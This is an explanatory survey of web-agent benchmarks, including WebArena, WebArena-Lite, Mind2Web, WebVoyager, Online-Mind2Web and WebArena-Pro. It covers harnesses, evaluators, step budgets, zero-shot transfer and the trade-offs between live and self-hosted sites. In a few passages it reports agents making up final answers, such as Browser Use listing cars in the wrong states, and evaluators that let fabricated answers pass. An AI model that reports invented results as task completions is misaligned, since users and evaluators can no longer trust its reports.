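# Web-agent benchmarks on live and self-hosted websites, and what WebArena-Lite shows about zero-shot transfer

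## What web-agent benchmarks test and what transfer means

A web agent is an AI system, built around a language model, that carries out tasks in a web browser. Given an instruction in ordinary language, it reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it has found an answer or changed something on the site, for example by placing an order. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for checking each result. The main measure is usually the success rate, the percentage of tasks that the procedure accepts as completed. An agent that passes 51 of 165 tasks has a success rate of 30.9%.

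Early benchmarks such as MiniWoB (2018) used toy pages. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that pages in the MiniWoB++ version had 28 elements (links, buttons, text boxes) on average, compared with 1,135 on the real pages collected for the paper.

### One task from instruction to verdict

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 812 tasks that run on self-hosted copies of websites, which are working sites with fixed data on the tester's own computers. In one task, the agent has to find the three best-selling products of January 2023. It starts out logged in as the owner of an online shop, on the administration site for managing stock, orders and customers. The site runs on Magento, an open-source shop program.

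The harness is the software between the model and the browser. It shows pages to the model, passes on its actions and sets its limits. WebArena's harness can present a page as HTML (the page's source code), as a screenshot, or as an accessibility tree, a compact text outline with one numbered line for each relevant element. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a paper on training agents from the results of their own trial actions, prints part of the tree for the bestseller question. The agent is looking at the shop's product list, where REPORTS is link 1312 and Filters is button 2146. *VisualWebArena* (2024), which extends WebArena to tasks that depend on images, draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, and *WebArena-Pro* (2026) supplies both the tree and the screenshot.

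The model answers with one action from a short list: click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address, go back, or stop. Here it should click 1312. The harness performs the click, a submenu opens with headings such as Sales, Customers and Products, and the model receives the changed page. Clicking Filters would only have rearranged the product list, which has no sales figures. The model still has to open the Bestsellers report, set the period to Month and the date range to 1–31 January, run the report and read three rows. It then uses the stop action to give the three names as its answer.

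That route comes from *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. With up to 25 actions, GPT 5.5 failed the bestseller task when it had to find the report itself. It passed when the harness gave it written directions to the report.

Zhou and colleagues formalize the loop. The environment has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and a transition function T: S × A → S. At step t the agent picks an action aₜ based on the instruction, the current observation oₜ and its past actions and observations, and T determines the next state. The agent sees only the observation, which is roughly one browser tab, and not the full state, which includes the shop's whole database. A reward function then uses the full sequence of actions and states to determine whether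 the agent succeeded.

A run can also end without an answer if the agent uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take on one task. The budget was 30 in the first WebArena experiments, 15 or 25 in the runs by Gan and colleagues, and 30 or 40, depending on the task, in *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for languages with few digital resources. Zhou and colleagues also stopped a run after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent kept repeating the same action on the same page.

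### Who decides that a task is done

The evaluator decides whether the agent completed the task, and it can be a set of fixed rules, a language model or a person. WebArena uses both rules and a model. For questions with an answer, an exact-match rule accepts only text identical to a reference answer, while a looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, which suits a list of names. Where wording can vary freely ("2h58min" or "2 hour 58 minutes"), WebArena uses GPT-4 as an LLM judge to compare the answers. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39.

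Tasks that change something need another kind of check. If the agent is told to ask in a forum whether one needs a car in New York, a short program opens the latest post and checks for the right forum address and the required words. Some tasks have no solution, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not give, and the correct reply is "N/A".

Human reviewers are slower than automatic evaluators and often more lenient. In each of four GPT 5.5 settings, Gan and colleagues found 9 to 14 runs that met the request but had been rejected by WebArena's automatic evaluator.

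A success rate always depends on the harness as well as the model. The first WebArena prompt told the model to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction, its success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. Those figures are from 2023, and *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) puts the best multi-agent systems on public leaderboards above 70%. But the harness still matters. Lù and Reddy measured 31.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 381 WebArena tasks, while Gan and colleagues measured 13.9% for the same model on WebArena-Lite, which uses the same websites. Some of that gap must come from the choice of tasks, but Gan and colleagues raised their own figure to 18.8% just by having the harness keep a running memory for the model.

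### Four meanings of "unseen"

Transfer means that an agent succeeds in a setting other than the one it learned in. Whether a test measures transfer depends on what was new to the agent, and "unseen" can mean four things.

**A new task on a known site.** An agent trains on the shop's administration pages and then gets a question about them that was not in its training. The new question can be very similar to one it trained on. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are wordings with blanks to fill, so other versions of the bestseller question differ only in the period or the number of products. Tasks from the same template are not always equally hard, though. Zhou and colleagues point out that copying one named code repository is simple, while copying every repository that Facebook owns takes many repeated operations.

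Transfer can mean working on a new site of a known type. For example, an agent that has learned to use one shop's administration pages may have to use another shop's, which run on different software. It has learned what a sales report is, but not where to find one on the new site.

Transfer to a new type of site means that an agent that has practised on shops, forums and maps has to work on, say, a company's IT service desk.

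Transfer can mean handling a new version of a known site. For example, a shop updates its software, REPORTS moves into a side panel, and the date field becomes a calendar. Live websites change like this without notice, while a self-hosted copy stays the same until the tester changes it.

Deng and colleagues built test sets for all of these except the new version. They collected 2,350 tasks for Mind2Web by hiring workers to propose tasks on 137 popular websites and then perform them in a browser, while a tool recorded every action and saved every page. For the *cross-domain* test, they kept two areas, Information and Service, out of training. For the *cross-website* test, they held out individual websites from the other areas (ten, according to *Synapse* (2023), a paper on prompting agents with past runs). The *cross-task* test is a random fifth of the tasks that were left, so its websites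 also appear in training. The remaining 1,009 tasks are the training set.

Mind2Web scores one step at a time. The model receives the instruction, a saved page and the list of actions the human had taken so far, and must name the next element and the action to take on it. A step counts if both match the recording, and a task counts only if every step does. A model that got each step right 52% of the time, independently, would finish a seven-step task about once in a hundred attempts. In the cross-task test, Deng and colleagues' best fine-tuned model by step success got 52.0% of steps right and finished 5.2% of its tasks.

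| Test set | New to the agent | Tasks | Steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | Task | 252 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Cross-website | Task and website | 177 | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Cross-domain | Task, website and type of site | 912 | 39.6% | 2.9% |

Step accuracy fell by about 13 points on new websites, and no further when the type of site was also new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies more in how individual websites are laid out and respond than in their subject matter. The agent in *ScribeAgent* (2024), which had no training on Mind2Web, scored about the same on all three test sets, which suggests that the cross-task set isn't simply easier. GPT-4, also without that training, did fall from 36.2% on the cross-task set to 30.1% and 26.4% on the other two, but on only 50 tasks per set. On balance, the drop seems to come from the websites being unfamiliar.

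Part of the cross-task lead comes from similar tasks appearing in both training and test. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared the wording of tasks and found highly similar pairs with one task in the training set and the other in the cross-task test set. It introduced a new split that keeps near-duplicates of training tasks out of the test set.

### From matching steps to checking outcomes

Researchers still use Mind2Web's three settings, as in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026). But the main benchmarks for complete agents now score the outcome of a live run, because step matching accepts only the route that one person recorded. In the bestseller task, an agent that enters the dates before choosing the period gets the same report, but step matching would mark it wrong. *ScribeAgent* reports scoring errors like this on Mind2Web, where its agent lost credit for clicking an element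 that did exactly the same thing as the recorded one. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a saved page also cannot respond to an action that nobody recorded, so a valid detour fails at once.

Step matching can also overstate an agent's ability, because each step starts from the human's correct history and the agent never has to notice and recover from its own mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues therefore checked results instead of comparing the agent's actions with a recorded route. *VisualAgentBench* (2024), which introduced WebArena-Lite, likewise scores only whether the agent completed the task. *WebAgent-R1* (2025), a paper on training agents by trial and error, supports rule-based checks for the same reason, because several routes can succeed. Outcome scoring needs a website that responds to whatever the agent does, either a self-hosted copy or a live site. Online-Mind2Web, a successor to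 Mind2Web, runs on live sites.

Mind2Web holds some websites out of training so that agents can be tested on them. WebArena is a set of test tasks on a handful of sites, with no division between training and held-out sites, so what a WebArena score shows about transfer depends on what each team trained its agent on.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers use "zero-shot" in two ways. It can mean that the agent had no training on the test websites, or that its prompt contains no worked examples. The first WebArena agents were zero-shot only in the first sense. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no extra training on the sites, but each prompt included two worked examples, one from WebArena's shop and one from its map.

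*Agent Learning via Early Experience* uses "zero-shot" for a model's score before extra training, even on ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation where the prompts include an example. On WebArena-Lite, the paper's Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.6% zero-shot. It reached 4.9% after training on other agents' successful runs from the 647 WebArena tasks outside WebArena-Lite, and 8.5% when it also trained on the results of its own trial actions. Neither of these higher scores measures zero-shot transfer, because the training used different tasks on the same websites. The training and test tasks may also overlap. The paper's printed training example is the January 2023 bestseller question, which Gan and colleagues list as task 0 of WebArena-Lite, so either the example is only an illustration or the training data included a test task.

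Strict zero-shot transfer requires an agent to succeed on websites for which it had neither training nor worked examples. The GPT 5.5 run that passed the bestseller task does not qualify, because the agent was given directions to the right report, which help in much the same way as a worked example.

### The dispute

It is disputed whether a WebArena-Lite success rate shows that an agent can handle websites it never trained on. The best evidence that it does is that gains on WebArena's sites can come with gains elsewhere. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic tasks from those sites, and its success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena and from 33.3% to 51.5% on tasks in ServiceNow, a workplace platform not included in the training. But many of the agents have trained on the test websites, and those websites run on well-known open-source software that a base model, the model before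 any such training, may already know from the public web. The evaluator also rejects some correct runs, so the rate is uncertain by several points. And because the sites never change, a high score could reflect either general skill with web pages or familiarity with a few layouts. Testing the agent on a new site or a new kind of interaction would show which.

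## The case for testing on self-hosted copies of websites

Researchers build self-hosted copies of websites so they can repeat a test exactly, check what the agent did, and keep it from doing damage. They accept the risk that agents will adapt to those particular copies.

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena so that researchers could compare agents fairly over time. Many public websites block automated visitors with puzzles called CAPTCHAs, and their content can change between tests. If one agent passes a shopping task in March and another fails it in June, the tester can't tell whether the second agent is worse or the shop has changed. On a self-hosted copy, both agents see the same products at the same prices.

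The tester also controls the copy's data. After a run, a program can check whether an order exists and what it contains. On a public shop only the owner can do that, so the tester has to rely on screenshots and the agent's own report.

An agent that completes a shopping task on a live site makes a real purchase. *REAL*, a 2025 benchmark of imitation websites by Garg, Caples and colleagues, lists the cost and danger of such actions among its reasons to avoid live sites. It adds that outside testers can't make a public site run out of stock, slow down or return an error to see how an agent responds. Public sites pose similar problems for training. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, a 2026 paper on automatically cloning real sites, describes them as unsafe to explore, hard to reset and rarely able to supply feedback that a program can verify.

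Scores can vary between runs even on a fixed website, because language models choose their words partly at random. Zhou and colleagues kept this randomness high to encourage their agents to explore. When they ran GPT-3.5 again with the randomness turned off, its success rate was 6.28% instead of 6.16%.

### WebArena's websites

Zhou and colleagues chose which sites to copy by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and keeping the four most common types: online shops, forums, collaborative software development platforms, and content management systems. They built one of each from open-source software, then added a map and an encyclopedia.

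| Site | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Magento | About 90,000 products in over 300 categories |
| Shop administration | Magento's admin portal | Sample data from Magento's official guide |
| Forum | Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit | 95 forums, 127,390 posts, 661,781 users |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories, over 1,000 accounts that have contributed code |
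| Map | OpenStreetMap | Northeastern United States |
| Encyclopedia | Kiwix, a program for reading websites offline | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

There is also a calculator, a notepad, and the user manuals for GitLab and Magento.

On each of the four main sites, the agent is already logged in as a user with a history of activity. The shopper has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and the GitLab user maintains several popular projects and a few private ones. This allows questions such as when the user last bought shampoo, which the agent can answer only by checking the user's past orders.

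Some tasks involve several sites. In one, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a good route between them on the map, and write the route into the README file (the introductory page) of a GitLab repository.

Each site runs in its own Docker container, which packages the site's program, its database and everything else it needs, so the same site starts on any computer. To reset a site, the tester deletes the running container and starts a new one from the original package, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

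### WebArena's tasks, checks and human score

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves after exploring each site for a few minutes. A task had to take more than one or two actions, and they encouraged each other to add unusual conditions. The wording also had to work as a template, such as "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one", where the names of the two sites can be replaced. Each template has 3.3 versions on average.

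Testing an agent on several versions of a task shows whether it is consistent. GPT-4 was inconsistent, passing every version of only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues analysed.

The evaluator checks answers and changed content, and for tasks that end on a particular page, it also checks the URL. If the user asks to see the merge requests assigned to them (proposed code changes waiting for their review), the final URL must be GitLab's list of merge requests for that user. For tasks that change something, the evaluator fetches the content with a database query, an API request or a script that reads the page.

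Two people answered each question, and a third decided when they disagreed. GPT-4 is the judge in only 82 tasks, and in 49 of those it only checks whether two dates or durations are the same. Zhou and colleagues generated 900 test cases of each type, and GPT-4 got all of them right.

For a human comparison, five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24%, averaging 110 seconds per task, and did a little worse on questions (74.68%) than on other tasks (81.32%). About half of their failures were slips, such as giving a distance instead of a travel time or leaving out a requested email address, so a more careful person could beat 78%. But the students knew what a merge request was, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an average user may not. The agents did all 812 tasks, so their success rates are not exactly comparable with the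 students'.

### REAL's imitations of popular sites

WebArena's shopping site runs on real store software, but few people have shopped on the site. Garg and colleagues instead imitated 11 well-known services, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail, Uber and LinkedIn, and wrote 112 tasks for them. In one task, the agent has to book the place where the user last stayed in London, with at least 4.5 stars, for 12 to 14 December, and remind the landlord of the earlier stay.

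The sites are not strictly self-hosted, because Garg and colleagues host them publicly, which saves other researchers from running servers. Each visitor's changes stay in that visitor's browser storage, and opening a special address clears them. Prices, availability, messages, dates and time zones never change. Settings in the address can add delays or errors, such as a failure to find a driver on the Uber copy.

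When the agent finishes, the evaluator compares how the browser's storage changed during the run with a list of expected changes, and every one has to match exactly. An LLM judge grades answers to questions using a scoring guide for the task. If a task asks for both an action and an answer, both have to pass.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in 2025, completing 46 tasks (41.07%). Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 43 and GPT-4o 16. Those models are now old. REAL supports the argument mainly because it shows that a copy can include conditions a tester cannot create on a public site. Garg and colleagues did make the sites easier in one respect, by removing the login pages and CAPTCHAs.

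### Leftover changes and faulty checks

Critics of WebArena object that it does not reset itself between tasks, so, as *WebArena-Pro* points out, one task's changes persist into the next. Suppose an agent deletes a product review in one task and a later task asks how many reviews the product has. A correct count will then differ from the reference answer, and the evaluator will reject it.

Zhou and colleagues provided a way to reset the site, but they expected testers to use it only when needed, because many tasks only read the site. Resetting after every task that changes something keeps those changes from affecting later tasks. But two teams that reset at different times, or run the tasks in a different order, are running slightly different tests.

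*WebArena Verified*, a 2025 reworking of WebArena, reports that the benchmark also had vague task wordings and fragile checks, and treats these faults as normal for a benchmark of its age. It keeps WebArena's websites but changes the scoring. Its makers audited all 812 tasks, repaired the faulty checks, and rewrote unclear instructions. They replaced the rule that accepts any answer containing the right words with comparisons suited to the type of data. For tasks that change something on a site, they check the site's stored data. They report averages by template with 95% confidence intervals.

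ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, the page for the accompanying software, describes scoring agents from recorded network traffic between browser and site, so researchers can rescore old runs without starting the websites. The recording also helps to catch false successes. *Environment Maps* (2026), a paper on giving agents structured descriptions of websites, compared this method with checks written separately for each task, as in the original WebArena. The separate checks wrongly passed some tasks in which the agent had made things up or formatted its answer badly.

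WebArena Verified has no LLM judge. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the benchmark's makers reworded tasks so that answers can be checked exactly, and added the expected answer format to the agent's instructions. This makes the grading stable but changes the task slightly, so WebArena Verified scores aren't directly comparable with older WebArena scores. Scores on its Hard subset should be reported with a version number, because the paper describes 137 tasks and the software page lists 258.

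Parts of a self-hosted copy can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a single interface for agents' access to the web, reports scores on only 789 of the 812 WebArena Verified tasks, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded. This is a small loss over three years, but it shows that a copy stays the same only as long as someone keeps all its parts available.

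### Worn-out tasks and few websites

The best WebArena scores are now close to the students' 78.24%. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) lists 58.1% for OpenAI's computer-using agent and 61.7% for IBM's CUGA. The highest published score that Steel.dev tracks is 74.34%, by WebTactix, an agent that runs on the open model DeepSeek V3.2. That score excludes 13 tasks recorded as N/A and would be 73.2% if they counted as failures.

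Agents have so little room left to improve on the benchmark that it can no longer separate strong ones well, and some of the progress may be specific to WebArena. The tasks have been public since 2023, and Garg and colleagues note that on the copies, agents can exploit shortcuts that real sites would not have.

One answer is to produce new websites faster than agents can get used to them. *WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026), by WebArena's first author, uses AI agents to build websites from documents such as user manuals. According to the project's code page (web-arena-x, 2026), coding agents, which can see a site's code and data, write the site, its tasks and the programs that check them. Browser agents then use the site as a person would, and their results help to find and fix faults. One site imitates Gmail, and another reproduces the account settings of Linear, a tool for tracking software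 projects.

The first release had 10 websites and 1,260 tasks, and agents did notably worse on them than on hand-built benchmarks. Zhou takes this as a sign that the tasks are realistically complex. It could also mean that some of the generated tasks or checks are faulty, and the low scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Microsoft's *Echoverse*, another project that generates practice websites, suggests that now that researchers can make sites in bulk, the harder problem is quality, particularly keeping data consistent across screens and users.

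WebArena's small number of websites is a separate weakness. An agent can do well on one shop, one forum and one code platform and still struggle with a calendar. *WebForge* (2026) adds that self-hosted copies are too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays, which makes agents look more robust than they are. It also criticizes the expensive manual work that nearly all of them require. The point about delays doesn't apply to REAL, where the tester can set the delay. But a copy contains only the nuisances its makers thought to include.

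### WebArena-Pro's wider range

*WebArena-Pro*, from November 2026, is the fullest reply to these objections so far. It has 300 tasks on 20 web applications, including file storage, team chat, accounting, design and flight search. Nine are existing open-source programs, and the researchers built the other eleven with AI assistance. Each imitates a well-known service, such as Slack, Figma or Airbnb, without copying all of its features. Every task has its own template, and every application returns to its starting data before each task, so one agent's changes can't affect another's result.

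Of the 300 tasks, 204 use one application and 96 use two or more. In one multi-application task, the agent reads a support ticket about a failing network connection and writes a summary in a note-taking program, including the name of the person responsible. In 79 tasks, the agent has to listen to audio or watch video.

Each task has a rubric, a short list of conditions written by people. If an agent has to read a team chat and record a rescheduled meeting in a new file, the conditions are that the agent opened the chat, that it typed the right file name, that the file exists, and that the file gives the new day. The task counts as a success only if every condition holds.

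Up to three graders check each condition. A program first checks the site's stored data or looks for exact words in the answer. If it finds no match, a second program looks for patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took. If that fails, an LLM judge reads the trajectory, so that a correct but unexpected solution can still pass. When only one result can be right, such as an exact name, the first program decides alone. The judge, the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with human graders on 89.5% of conditions across 300 trajectories. The more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.6 did only about a point better.

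The table gives success rates for five of the agents, each with a limit of 50 steps. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are coding agents, harnesses built mainly for writing software. GenericAgent is a simpler harness made for browsing.

| Harness and model | All tasks | One application | Several applications | Text and images only | Audio or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 64.3% | 57.0% |
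| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% | 64.3% | 57.0% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% | 63.3% | 53.2% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 49.4% |
| GenericAgent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 35.8% | 18.8% | 26.2% | 41.8% |

Codex and Claude Code each completed 187 of the 300 tasks. Chance could move a score like that by about five points either way, so the order of the top three is not settled. The drop on tasks with several applications is clearer. Every agent in the study did worse on these tasks, and Codex's score fell by 15 points.

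Many failures came near the end of a task. Kimi 3.1 Pro collected the details for a sales order from two programs and filled in the order in a third, but ran out of steps before saving it. Codex wrote six code files on its own machine but never finished putting them into the file-storage application. An evaluator that checked only the agent's plan or early steps could have missed both failures.

The 62.3% can't be compared with the 74.34% on WebArena, because a success rate depends heavily on how the tasks were picked. Before release, an AI agent tried every candidate task, and the researchers threw out any that it solved on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro in GenericAgent scored 77.0% on their separate set of 100 easier development tasks, against about 30% on the 300 test tasks.

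WebArena-Pro's results may also understate what the strongest models can do, because the benchmark did not test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement says the model sets a new frontier in using computers and browsers.

### How much the harness matters

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.0% of WebArena-Pro's tasks in OpenCode and 30.3% in GenericAgent. The difference of almost 18 points is larger than the gap between Gemini and GPT 6.1 Sol when both run in coding agents.

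Media access accounts for little of the gap between GenericAgent and OpenCode. The model received audio and video directly in GenericAgent, but written transcripts and still frames in OpenCode. *WebArena-Pro* also reports a GenericAgent run with transcripts and frames, which scored 29.3%. On the 221 tasks that need neither audio nor video, the gap was wider, at 47.5% against 26.2%.

The two harnesses give the model different ways to work. In GenericAgent, the model gets the current page at each step, writes out its reasoning, and chooses one action. In OpenCode, it can also search within a page, run commands on its own machine, save notes to files, and start helper agents. Gemini ran commands on its machine 1,126 times over the 300 tasks. The step limit also restricts coding agents like OpenCode less, because looking at a page does not use up a step. In GenericAgent, 52.2% of failed runs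 across eight model set-ups ended at the 50-step limit, compared with 32.1% of Gemini's failed runs in OpenCode.

*WebArena-Pro* warns against attributing such gaps to the model or the harness alone, because tools, computing time and the number of words processed all varied, and it calls for repeated runs. But when both sides use the same model, the gap must come mostly from the setup around the model.

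WebArena gives similar evidence. Hwang and colleagues reached 56.3% there with GLM-4-32B, an open model, without further training, while GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, scored 31.4% using GenericAgent. Their harness divides each page into sections with one-sentence summaries, and the model opens only the sections that seem relevant. The harness also combines routine sequences, such as filling in and submitting a form, into a single action.

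Part of the agent's advantage comes from knowing the sites. Before the test, a program clicks through each website and saves a map of its pages and menus, which the agent can use in every task. Hwang and colleagues count this as ordinary preparation, like a person remembering the layout of a familiar site. But the 56.3% therefore doesn't measure how well the agent does on websites it has never visited. The map also stays correct indefinitely on a self-hosted copy, whereas on a public site it would go out of date with the next redesign.

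## The case for testing on live websites

Researchers who test on live websites argue that copies of a few websites cannot represent the web. People will send agents to sites that nobody has prepared for them, and each site has its own way to pick a date or filter a list. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Illusion of Progress?* that self-hosted benchmarks will always have few sites because a modern website is so hard to replicate in full. AI-built imitation sites have since weakened this argument. But Xue and colleagues also point out that differences in site design can make the same request easy on one site and hard on another, which remains true even if copies become easier to build.

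Real pages are also more complicated than copies. *Agent-E* (2024), a paper on a web agent from Emergence AI, describes WebArena's pages as much simpler than real ones and gives this as its reason for not testing on them. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, list features that copies often lack, such as advanced date pickers, pages that keep loading as the visitor scrolls, and content embedded from other sites. Some live pages also draw content as graphics outside the page's normal structure, so an agent that reads only the code may miss it.

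### WebVoyager

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent and a benchmark with the same name. The researchers ran the agent on the open web and accepted floating ads, pop-up windows and constant updates, because they think a good agent has to cope with them. Some tasks also need current information. In one, the agent has to find the Apple shop nearest a given postcode with an iPad cover available for pickup, and the answer depends on that day's stock.

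The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 well-known sites, including Amazon, Booking.com, GitHub, Google Flights and ESPN. To build it, He and colleagues adapted a first batch of tasks from Mind2Web and had GPT-4 Turbo write about 100 more in the same style. They corrected these by hand and used them as examples for generating the rest.

Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable reference answer. The others are open-ended, have many right answers, or depend on things that change, such as ticket prices. Fixed rules can't grade such tasks, so people reviewed each run's screenshots and actions to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Limited to 15 steps, the agent completed 59.1% of the tasks using GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. A version that saw only the accessibility tree completed 40.1%. The gap was widest on sites with calendars. On Booking.com, the text-only version completed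 2.3% of the tasks and the version with screenshots completed 43.2%.

He et al. also tried GPT-4V as an LLM judge. On 300 tasks, it agreed with the human verdict 85.3% of the time when shown every screenshot and 75.3% when shown only the last. Measured success rates also depended on the judge. The agent running on Claude 3 Opus had a success rate of 52.8% when GPT-4V was the judge and 61.6% when Claude 3 Opus judged the same runs.

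WebVoyager covers only part of what its supporters value in live sites. It excludes websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, two of the most common obstacles on the real web.

### Online-Mind2Web and its judge

By early 2025, developers were reporting WebVoyager scores close to 90%. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy. To check, they built a simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer, without otherwise using the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

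Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Its developers first checked 650 random tasks from Mind2Web, which was less than two years old, and found that 47% no longer worked or had out-of-date recorded solutions. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from an earlier live version of Mind2Web, and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. They dropped ambiguous tasks and, like He and colleagues, avoided sites with strong protection against bots.

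A task is easy if a person needed at most five steps (83 tasks), medium if it took six to ten (143), and hard if it took more (74). The simple search agent solved 22 of 100 sampled tasks, including about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

Each agent started on the right website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from the task, the list of actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

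Because human judging is slow, Xue and colleagues also built an LLM judge called WebJudge. It works in three steps. One of their tasks that can illustrate these steps is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 on the car-pricing site KBB and sort them by highest price.

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. Here those would be the make, the range of years, and the sorting by price.
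2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only screenshots that score 3 or more, so a long run does not flood the judge with images.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

In the last step, a filter must match the request exactly, and typing all the conditions into a search box doesn't count. OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent released in January 2025, set the years to 2001–2012 in the Mercedes task, which counts as a failure.

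WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents sometimes make things up. When asked for cars near Kentwood, Michigan, the agent Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California. WebVoyager's judge reads the final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that it often accepted false ones. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and WebVoyager's judge agreed with them on 78.7%.

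That agreement may slightly overstate WebJudge's accuracy. WebJudge's instructions include the 2001–2012 mistake as an example of failure, which suggests that Xue and colleagues adjusted them using some of the runs they later tested on. They also tried a more general version on 1,302 runs from other benchmarks. People had accepted 82.0% of the runs that this version accepted, but it accepted only 47.8% of the runs that people had accepted. WebJudge's errors don't always cancel out on Online-Mind2Web either. It gave Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 a success rate of 47.3%, nine points below the human figure.

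### Scores in 2025 and since

In the 2025 tests, most agents scored far lower on Online-Mind2Web than they had on WebVoyager. Browser Use had reported 89% on WebVoyager but completed 30.0% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Agent-E fell from 73% to 28.0%, and Operator from 87% to 61.3%. Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3% on Online-Mind2Web. Apart from Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7, the agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, which scored 30.7%.

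Different step limits explain some of this. To control costs, Xue and colleagues stopped SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps and Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. When Operator succeeded, it took on average 2.6 times as many steps as a person. A tight step limit would have ruled out such long exploration.

Those results are now out of date. The table gives some later scores on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's two figures come from the news site Aigazine, the next three from Steel.dev's leaderboard for the benchmark, and the last from Princeton University's.

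| System | Success rate | How far others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI's figure, raw data not public |
| ChatGPT Atlas Agent Mode | 70.9% | OpenAI's figure |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | The company's own AI judge |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Browser Protocol | 90.53% | Results for all 300 tasks public |
| TinyFish | 90.0% | All 300 runs public |
| GPT-5 in SeeAct | 42.33% | Run by the Princeton team |

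The two scores with public results are also about 90%, so agents have clearly improved a great deal since Operator's 61.3%. The ranking of the top scores is much less informative. Steel.dev warns that Browser Use's and OpenAI's scores are not directly comparable because they used different judges. The tasks may differ too, since Xue and colleagues promised to replace any that stopped working. All the models in the table now have successors, and, as on WebArena, the best scores leave little room for improvement.

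The Princeton figures are lower partly because they are older, and the team has stopped adding new models. They are still useful for comparing harnesses. GPT-5 scored higher in SeeAct (42.33%) than in Browser Use (32.00%), while Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher in Browser Use (40.00%) than in SeeAct (36.67%). Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that no harness is best for every model.

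WebVoyager is also nearly saturated. Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager*, a table of published results from April 2026, lists a GPT-5 agent at 90.6%, Google's computer-use model at 88.6%, and MolmoWeb-8B, a small open model, at 78.2%.

### Why Operator's 87% became 68.6%

Akkil and colleagues had two people review all 643 WebVoyager tasks. They found that more than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. About 15% asked for facts that a model might already know or could find with one search, such as the men's 100-metre world record. Some instructions were misleading, telling the agent to "book" a hotel when it only had to find one. Nothing kept the agent on the intended website, so if it got stuck on a recipe site, it could look for the recipe through a search engine.

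Akkil and colleagues' new version, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks. Each one names its website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script fills in the dates on the day of the test, for example 20 days ahead, so that every agent has to click equally far through a calendar. Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and wrote down what counts as success for each. Two people judged every run and agreed 95.9% of the time. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the agent may try again after an outage, but not after its own mistake.

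Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks. It passed every task on Apple's website and 35% of those on Booking.com, and its times ranged from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

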